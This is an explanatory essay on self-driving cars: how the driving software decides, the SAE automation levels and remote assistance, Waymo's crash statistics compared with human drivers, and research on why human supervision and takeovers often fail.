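# Should autonomous vehicles be allowed to make their own decisions?

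## What does a driverless car decide, and where can a person be given authority?

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle that software can steer, accelerate and brake with nobody at the controls. Engineers tested radio-controlled cars in the 1920s, and research groups in Japan, the United States and Germany built vehicles that partly guided themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, began offering paid taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat in 2020. In September 2026 it completed about 51,000 such rides a day in California alone, according to state regulator's figures reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and others run smaller services, and Aurora operates trucks with no driver. Some lawmakers, cities, unions and safety engineers want to put a person back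 in charge of at least part of the driving. A person can have real authority only over decisions that leave enough time for a person to make them, so what this could achieve depends on which decisions they have in mind.

Suppose a robotaxi picks up a passenger after dark for a ride across town. It brakes when a pedestrian steps out between two parked vans, and later changes lanes to pass a delivery truck. It then has to cross a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights. It takes a longer route because a road is closed, and after dropping off the passenger it drives to a depot instead of accepting another fare. The software decided each of these things only in the sense that it selected one of several possible actions, which does not imply understanding or intention.

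SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, publishes the field's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The taxonomy sorts driving decisions into three kinds. Operational decisions are split-second corrections of speed or steering, such as braking for the pedestrian. Tactical decisions include changing lane and crossing the dark junction, and strategic decisions include choosing a route or ending a shift. The taxonomy groups the operational and tactical parts as the "dynamic driving task" and leaves out the strategic part, since in an ordinary car the user decides where to go and when. In a robotaxi fleet, software may decide that too, for purposes the operating company sets.

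Operational decisions leave no time for consultation. A car needs *vt* + *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 30 miles per hour, it covers 13.4 metres every second. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 13 metres, so a one-second delay doubles the stopping distance to about 26 metres. Someone in the driver's seat with a foot near the pedal may act within that second, but someone who must first receive an alert, open a video feed and make sense of the scene will not.

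There are a few seconds to make a tactical decision while the car is moving, and much more time once it has stopped. At the dark junction, the car can wait at the line while a distant person looks through its cameras. A stationary car holds up everyone behind it, but there could be hardly any remote help if the car could not wait.

Strategic decisions allow minutes or more for deliberation, and people make many of them in advance. One rider in Austin reported that a ten-minute trip in a Tesla Cybercab, the company's purpose-built robotaxi, had turned into a seventy-minute detour. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, attributes this to the car still being unable to use highways. The routing software chose the route, but only from the roads Tesla allowed it to use.

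### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged. Designs differ, but the classic one works in four steps. Cameras, radar and in many designs lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feed a perception stage. This turns raw signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable identity: a pedestrian, say, twelve metres ahead and moving left at walking pace. A prediction stage estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability on each. The planning stage then generates candidate paths for the car itself and scores them. In a textbook planner the score is a weighted sum:

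cost = *w*₁ × collision risk + *w*₂ × rule-breaking + *w*₃ × discomfort + *w*₄ × delay

The software takes the path with the lowest total penalty. Holding speed past the parked vans adds no penalty for discomfort or delay, but its collision penalty is large, so the software chooses to brake hard. A control stage converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

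With a planner like this, an engineer can look up the weights and see why the car braked. Much driving software no longer works that way and uses neural networks instead. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the outputs fit recorded examples. Developers first adopted networks for perception and now also use them for prediction and planning. Some train a single network to turn camera images directly into a path.

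Such a network can learn from recordings of traffic to stop when a police officer raises a hand, or to do something close to that, without anyone writing the rule. The learned response is spread across settings that mean nothing individually. An engineer who wants to know why the car rolled forward can replay the scene, change the officer's coat or the angle of the arm, and measure the effect. These tests reveal a pattern with exceptions, rather than a rule the engineer could read and correct. A regulator can object to a written rule before any car follows it, but flaws in a learned response may appear only in testing or on the road.

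### Levels, conditions and remote help

SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5 according to what is left for the human to do.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | If the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Human | Human | Human |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two | Human | Human |
| 2, partial | System does both | Human, who supervises | Human |
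| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, when the system requests it |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System, wherever a typical driver could drive |

The term ADS applies only to Level 3 and above. A level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 4 while it parks itself.

Levels 1 to 4 each apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds and conditions in which engineers designed the system to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When a Level 4 vehicle leaves its domain or suffers a serious fault, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that may be on the road shoulder or in the lane it was travelling in. The risk is minimal only in comparison with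 driving on, and a car stopped in a traffic lane can still be a hazard.

In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives the ADS information or advice, while the ADS continues to do all of the driving. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

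The levels are too coarse, though, to show what authority a person has over the car. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intended the feature to do, and no set of tests can settle it conclusively. A prototype whose test driver watches every move and a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat can both be Level 4. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, therefore sets the levels aside and sorts people into six roles by the job they do: an operator drives, a supervisor watches and intervenes, a decider answers questions, a responder deals with incidents, and others stand by or maintain the equipment. A supervisor must notice trouble unprompted, while a decider waits for the software to send a request and so can do nothing about a danger the software has missed.

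### Five arrangements

Levels and roles together give five ways to divide authority between a person and a car:

1. A human drives.
2. A human supervises from the seat.
3. A remote human drives, or must approve what the car proposes.
4. A remote human advises and the car decides.
5. The car decides with no human available.

People still drive nearly all vehicles on the road. A car with automatic emergency braking is still driven by a person, because the system brakes only for a moment and then leaves the driver with the whole task.

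Carmakers mostly sell private buyers systems that a person in the driver's seat must supervise. Mercedes-Benz planned to open early access to its MB.Drive Assist Pro in selected Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, and Tesla has long sold its Full Self-Driving feature on similar terms. Robotaxi developers use the same arrangement for testing, with an employee in the vehicle as a safety monitor, who watches the automation and can intervene. At Level 3, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must be ready for a takeover, when control passes from the automation to a human driver. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams but withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of a Level 2 system.

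The role of remote staff is harder to observe from outside the companies. Seven developers described it in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, including Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). None of the seven relies on remote driving for ordinary travel. Tesla comes closest. According to its letter, remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

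Two of the companies use remote approval. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes something outside its pre-approved behaviour, a remote agent may approve it or suggest an alternative. When a Motional vehicle meets an unusual obstruction, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent accepts the plan or draws another. In both cases the ADS checks the road again before the vehicle moves and will not carry out a plan it rates as unsafe, so either the agent or the ADS can prevent the manoeuvre.

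Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Aurora describe their remote staff as advisers. The vehicle sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, a person supplies a fact or suggests a path, and the ADS uses or rejects the suggestion. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, and the company says its software resolves most requests before anyone answers. Tesla's robotaxis mostly work this way too, although the company lets its operators change a vehicle's path. By early November 2026, Tesla was running them with no safety monitor on board in seven cities in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Fort Worth launch.

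Koopman rejects the word "advice" for much of this work. *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* gives the examples of a car that asks whether a traffic light is red, or whether it may pass a stopped school bus. Both are confirmation checks, in which the car asks a remote person to confirm its reading of a scene before it proceeds, and both are part of ordinary driving. Koopman argues that the person takes part in the decision if the answer changes what the car does, and that there would be no reason to ask if it changed nothing.

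The companies can fairly reply that a second opinion is useful even when it only confirms the first. They can also reply that their software can refuse bad advice, but this safeguard is more limited than it seems. An ADS can reject a suggested path because its own sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer about a traffic light, since it requested help because it could not read the light with enough confidence. Whether a person is advising or approving therefore depends on the question as much as on the company's label, and can change several times a day for one vehicle.

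The remaining possibility is a car with no person to turn to. None of the seven companies runs its whole service this way, and Koopman expects robotaxis to need people who can answer their questions for the foreseeable future. But even cars with remote staff must sometimes act alone. When a pedestrian steps out in front of a car with no driver, remote staff can't respond in time, and they can't help if the connection fails. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving without contact until they find a place to stop.

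### Two senses of "independent"

People who object to cars making their own decisions may have either of two kinds of independence in mind. In the weaker kind, a car acts without a human taking part at that moment, as driverless cars now do all day. In the stronger kind, a car would act on a policy that no human had set, which no driverless car now does. Such a policy covers where the car may drive, how much risk it accepts to save time, and when it must send for help.

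SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly for this reason. In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced ADS runs on algorithms that people supplied and follows its users' commands. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a more practical objection from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He says the technology is highly automated but not autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

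In November 2026 a few officials and managers changed what thousands of driverless cars could do, and the cars had no part in the decision. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. At the end of the month the company had two open recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no lasting remedy for it yet and kept the cars off freeways.

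People who set a policy still cannot foresee everything a car will do under it, especially when its software is learned. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and brought the service back in stages from late July. The regulator found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections. People could bar the whole fleet from freeways at once, but they could not make the software recognise a closed lane just by requiring it to.

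## How safe are cars that drive with nobody at the wheel?

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and the difference is largest for crashes that seriously injure someone. There is much less evidence about other companies. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

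| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The first row is calculated from two published figures. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number was therefore 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, so Waymo had 3. Based on Waymo's rates for each city, two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

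The percentage is imprecise because it is based on a count of only three. The usual 95% interval for that count is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the benchmark is correct. The count could also rise without any new crash, because Waymo relies on police reports to class an injury as serious and publishes before it has obtained all of them.

But the result has held up as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over about 220 million miles to the end of March, a 94% reduction. That implies 50 expected crashes and 3 observed. Waymo's count was already 3 about 50 million miles earlier, and human drivers would have had about eight more serious crashes over that added distance.

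### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers by dividing the crashes police recorded in the counties where it operates by the miles people drove there. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its own cars use. It leaves out freeways, so the cars that entered closed freeway lanes don't affect these figures. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights each district by how much its own cars drive there.

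Crash rates here are based on the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one vehicle in a crash per 100 miles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing crashes per mile for human drivers with vehicles in crashes per mile for Waymo would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

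The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. If another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light, the crash counts in full against Waymo, and the human benchmark follows the same rule. Both counts also leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash. If a driver swerves around a robotaxi stopped in the lane and hits someone else, the robotaxi is not counted, although it may have helped cause the crash. This would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do.

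The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report every one it knows of. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, in effect dividing it by 0.68. The national estimate may not fit each city, but even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

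### Earlier and outside studies

In 2025, when Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles, Waymo researchers led by Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison that sorted crashes into eleven types. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against an expected 404. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169, and these collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

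Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted third-party liability claims, in which people seek compensation from the insurer of a vehicle they hold responsible. Over the first 3.8 million miles, it found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have generated, and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have generated roughly 75 and 25, so these were reductions of 88% and 92%.

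Swiss Re also tested whether Waymo's advantage comes from having newer cars, with better brakes and crash-avoidance features. Compared with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims per mile. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo's two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate.

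The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

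Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, in 50 million miles of driving. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its rate for all crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

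In San Francisco, the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human-driven vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from differences in geography and data. Waymo's choice is better in principle, since a taxi that works in crowded streets should be compared with the people who drive there. But it requires more modelling, which readers have to take on trust.

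Waymo's injury rate is lower than the human rate even without Waymo's adjustments. Its rate across all five areas is 0.67 per million miles, 55% below the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study. This comparison is harsh, and rather mismatched because the IIHS rate covers four of those areas and an earlier period.

Jang compared the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data and so allows the study to include every company that reports to NHTSA. The study set 576 crashes from 2021 to 2024, in which the automated vehicle had no driver aboard, against a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers, depending on how Jang selected the crashes. The share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share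 among human drivers.

Other vehicles rear-ended automated vehicles about eight times as often as automated vehicles rear-ended them. Human-driven vehicles rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended. If the automated vehicles braked abruptly, they would have helped cause some of these crashes and would deserve less credit for being the one hit. Jang found no sign of this, though the test was indirect.

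For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, journalists read the reports on 78 serious crashes one by one. Waymo had reported the crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and the journalists thought it unlikely that the company could have prevented most of them.

These checks are not fully independent of Waymo, which supplies the mileage for every crash rate and wrote the crash reports that the IIHS researchers and the journalists read. Jang found that such accounts can mislead. In 26 crashes, contact records, which list the parts that touched, showed that the automated vehicle was the one that struck. A language model that read the companies' descriptions agreed in only 7 of those crashes, so Jang used the contact records for the rear-end result. Two of the IIHS researchers had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for studies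 like these.

Waymo publishes the data behind its counts so others can recalculate them, and NHTSA can act against a company that misreports. The agency did so after Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car injured a pedestrian.

### Empty cars, easier streets and average drivers

A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, but nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty. Among the more severe crashes, Jang found that someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles, 44% involving occupied automated vehicles and 14% involving empty ones. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. This makes the injury figures weaker evidence of safety, but not the airbag figures, since a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is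 in the seats. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive without passengers. At Waymo's injury rate, which is 82% lower than that of human drivers, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace to cancel the safety gain. But a robotaxi ride of any length adds some road risk if it replaces a train journey.

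Waymo's cars may also drive on easier streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo does more of its driving on slow streets, where severe crashes are less likely, but nobody has the data on human mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the record gives little evidence about winter driving. The time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if Waymo does an unusually large share of its driving then, the human crash rate used as the benchmark is too low.

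The human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. This is reasonable when a robotaxi replaces an ordinary car trip, because such people are part of ordinary traffic. It is much less useful for judging a proposal to put a sober, trained employee behind the wheel. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but such drivers have no known crash rate on real roads because no one knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also says that public data do not allow a full comparison with taxi drivers. Its record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average human driving, but weaker evidence that they are safer than a good professional driver.

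### Deaths

US roads have recently had roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. However, the national rate includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts people killed, not vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data are a closer match. Human drivers in its four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect six involvements in 271.3 million miles.

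Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not publish a separate one. At least three fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. Humanoid Liability lists one in San Francisco in January 2025. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another driver hit the motorcyclist and fled, according to the company's account in Boing Boing (2025).

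The third was in Dallas in August 2026. Police told Fox 4 that a vehicle hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way (*Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*, 2026). According to Waymo's account in Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026), its empty car had detected the man about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour before he struck its left rear side.

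The Dallas crash falls outside the five areas and the period that Waymo's figures cover. If the other two crashes are the only fatal ones within those limits, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes where human drivers would have been in about six. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer by luck about 6% of the time. If the expected number were 3.4 instead of six, that would happen about a third of the time. The deaths are consistent with a large improvement but are not enough to establish one.

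Waymo has tried to get around the small numbers with simulation. It reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes people already have, but it cannot reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

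In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety question was still open and that there are many better ways to prevent road deaths. The question is still open for deaths, but it is now hard to say the same about injuries, at least for Waymo on the streets it serves. Police reports, insurance claims and airbag counts all show large differences in its favor.

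### Why the record does not extend to every company

US rules require companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that a person would probably have reported, some of them with a safety monitor aboard. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers are high.

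Their study ended in December 2024, before Tesla ran robotaxis without monitors, and it includes no crash rate for Tesla, for Aurora's trucks or for Baidu, which runs robotaxis mainly in China. Waymo's rate is not a reliable estimate of theirs. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, without the lidar that Waymo uses. Aurora's trucks are far heavier than a taxi and spend much of their time on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

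Cruise is the clearest reason not to treat driverless cars as a single group. It offered the same kind of service as Waymo, partly on the same San Francisco streets. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations that October. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's driverless crashes, compared with 16% of Waymo's. These percentages are not crash rates, and they come from too few crashes to rank the two companies. But a regulator who had approved Cruise based only on Waymo's record would have had no evidence about Cruise's own safety.

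Even Waymo's own record does not carry over fully to a new city or a new version of its software. Jang approaches this as an insurer would, by combining a city's own claims history with a wider average. The share given to the city's own history is called the credibility weight. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang calculated weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so an insurer would draw less than half of its estimate for any of these cities from that city's own record. A new city has no record to draw on. A software update can raise or lower the risk across the whole fleet overnight, whereas the population of human drivers changes slowly.

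Waymo's 271 million miles also include remote assistance from people, which the company says was part of its design from the beginning and helped it expand safely. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

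The federal data do not show how much remote help contributes to the low crash rate. They put remote driving and remote assistance in one category and do not record how often that help prevented a crash. The figures therefore cover cars that make their own decisions with a person available to advise them, and there is no comparable record for cars without such a person.

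## Does a person at the wheel make an automated car safer?

A person in the driver's seat can make weak driving software much safer, but there is little evidence that a person does the same for good software. The person helps most when trouble builds slowly and least in the split-second emergencies that people tend to picture when they ask for a human at the wheel.

One argument for a human monitor is that people can make sense of unfamiliar scenes. Someone who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones on a freeway still understands that the lane is closed, whereas Waymo's cars kept driving into closed lanes even after the company corrected its software. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on the study of how people work with machines, argues that the variability of human performance is an asset, because few safety measures would work without people who adapt to circumstances,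 and that specialists too often treat it as a fault to remove.

Drivers catch some errors that software misses. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking control from Level 2 systems on real roads. The researchers examined 749 of the more dangerous cases by hand. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. But the collection contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to take over.

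Supervised testing has also produced few serious crashes. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, counted 145 crashes in 9.2 million miles of automated driving with a safety monitor aboard in San Francisco between late 2019 and late 2022. Three did major damage to the test car, and 23 involved a reported injury. The true number of injuries may be higher, since the companies' reports often described only their own vehicle and the people in it.

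### Why supervision breaks down

The classic argument against relying on a person to monitor automation predates automated cars. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is harder than running the process by hand.

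Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. More happens on a city street than on a laboratory display, but a person monitoring an automated car is watching for software mistakes, which may be rare. If a robotaxi averages 25 miles per hour and needs the monitor to intervene once every 500 miles, that is once every 20 hours, or about twice in a working week. If it needs intervention only once every 50,000 miles, the monitor will wait 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

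Drowsiness makes this worse. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) describes an experiment that used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving to reproduce passive fatigue, the sleepiness that comes from having too little to do.

Drivers also trust automation more with each uneventful mile. In a month-long study by IIHS and MIT, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some did so more as they grew used to the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Automated steering seems to be the important factor. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that Volvo S90 drivers who used only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but not steering,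 were less likely to lose focus than when they drove unassisted.

A person who is still watching must then notice the failure, often without an alarm. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the software misreads the road and so gives no warning. Bainbridge had already written that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account. Nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

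When the car ahead slows and the automated car has not yet braked, the person at the wheel cannot tell whether it will brake late or not at all. Waiting to find out uses up the time needed to stop. But a person who intervened whenever they were unsure would take over constantly, often when the software was about to respond correctly.

The person monitoring the car also has to understand the scene and act on it. Operators in the industrial plants Bainbridge described sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act at once has very little information to go on. Skills also fade without practice, and a takeover usually comes when something unusual has happened and the driving is hardest.

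Drivers have years of practice, and many still drive by hand every day. Loss of skill is therefore a less pressing problem for owners of partly automated cars than for someone who only monitors a chemical plant. But practice doesn't do much to keep drivers attentive while the automation is on.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have timed takeovers in many experiments. Usually, a volunteer in a driving simulator lets the automation drive, sometimes while playing a game or reading a text, until a warning sounds or a hazard appears. Researchers then measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 sets of conditions, the average time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69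 to 19.79 seconds.

Participants took over fastest in urgent situations, needing 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little or no risk of a collision. In studies that made direct comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 seconds and leaving out the warning added 0.58 seconds. People were a second faster the second time they had to take over in the same experiment. This suggests that volunteers who expect a test react faster than drivers surprised on an ordinary trip.

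An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in non-emergencies, after either watching the system or reading a newspaper. Drivers took longer after reading, and their times varied more. Solar Daily reported that response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 miles per hour. Stanton told the University of Southampton that designers should accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

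The table shows how far a car travels during such delays if its speed does not change.

| Time before the driver acts | Seconds | At 30 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 1.9 | 25 m | 55 m |
| Average, Level 2 conditions | 2.14 | 29 m | 62 m |
| Average, all conditions | 2.72 | 36 m | 79 m |
| Average, holding a device | 3.61 | 48 m | 105 m |
| Longest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 25.7 | 345 m | 747 m |

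These distances exclude braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour towards a stopped truck 100 metres away that its software has not detected. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 60 metres. A driver who takes 2.14 seconds to start braking has 38 metres left and hits the truck at about 40 miles per hour. In town at 30 miles per hour, a driver with the same delay would stop in about 42 metres, including the distance travelled before braking. The driver therefore has a much better chance of avoiding a crash there, provided the hazard is visible from that far away.

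Almost all of these 129 studies took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time available generally took longer to respond but handled the takeover better (as cited in Liang, 2025).

Braking does not end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers using time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. In that time a car covers 16 metres at 30 miles per hour and 35 metres at 65.

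This does not show that the drivers responded badly. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision rises only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*. Steady braking at half that rate, *c*²/2*s*, is enough to avoid the collision. With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, those thresholds are 3.3 and 1.7 metres per second squared, so a driver who brakes at 2.5 will avoid the crash even though the time to collision falls at first. The recordings do show that the hand-over often comes when the danger is still growing. The drivers in the study used, or recorded with, an add-on driving system called openpilot, so they may know more about automation than most owners do.

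### What happens on ordinary roads

US insurance research has found little sign that cars with partial automation crash less than similar cars without it, as they should if supervision worked well. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of IIHS, found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than those without. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMW's equivalent brought no statistically significant further reduction either, according to IIHS (2024).

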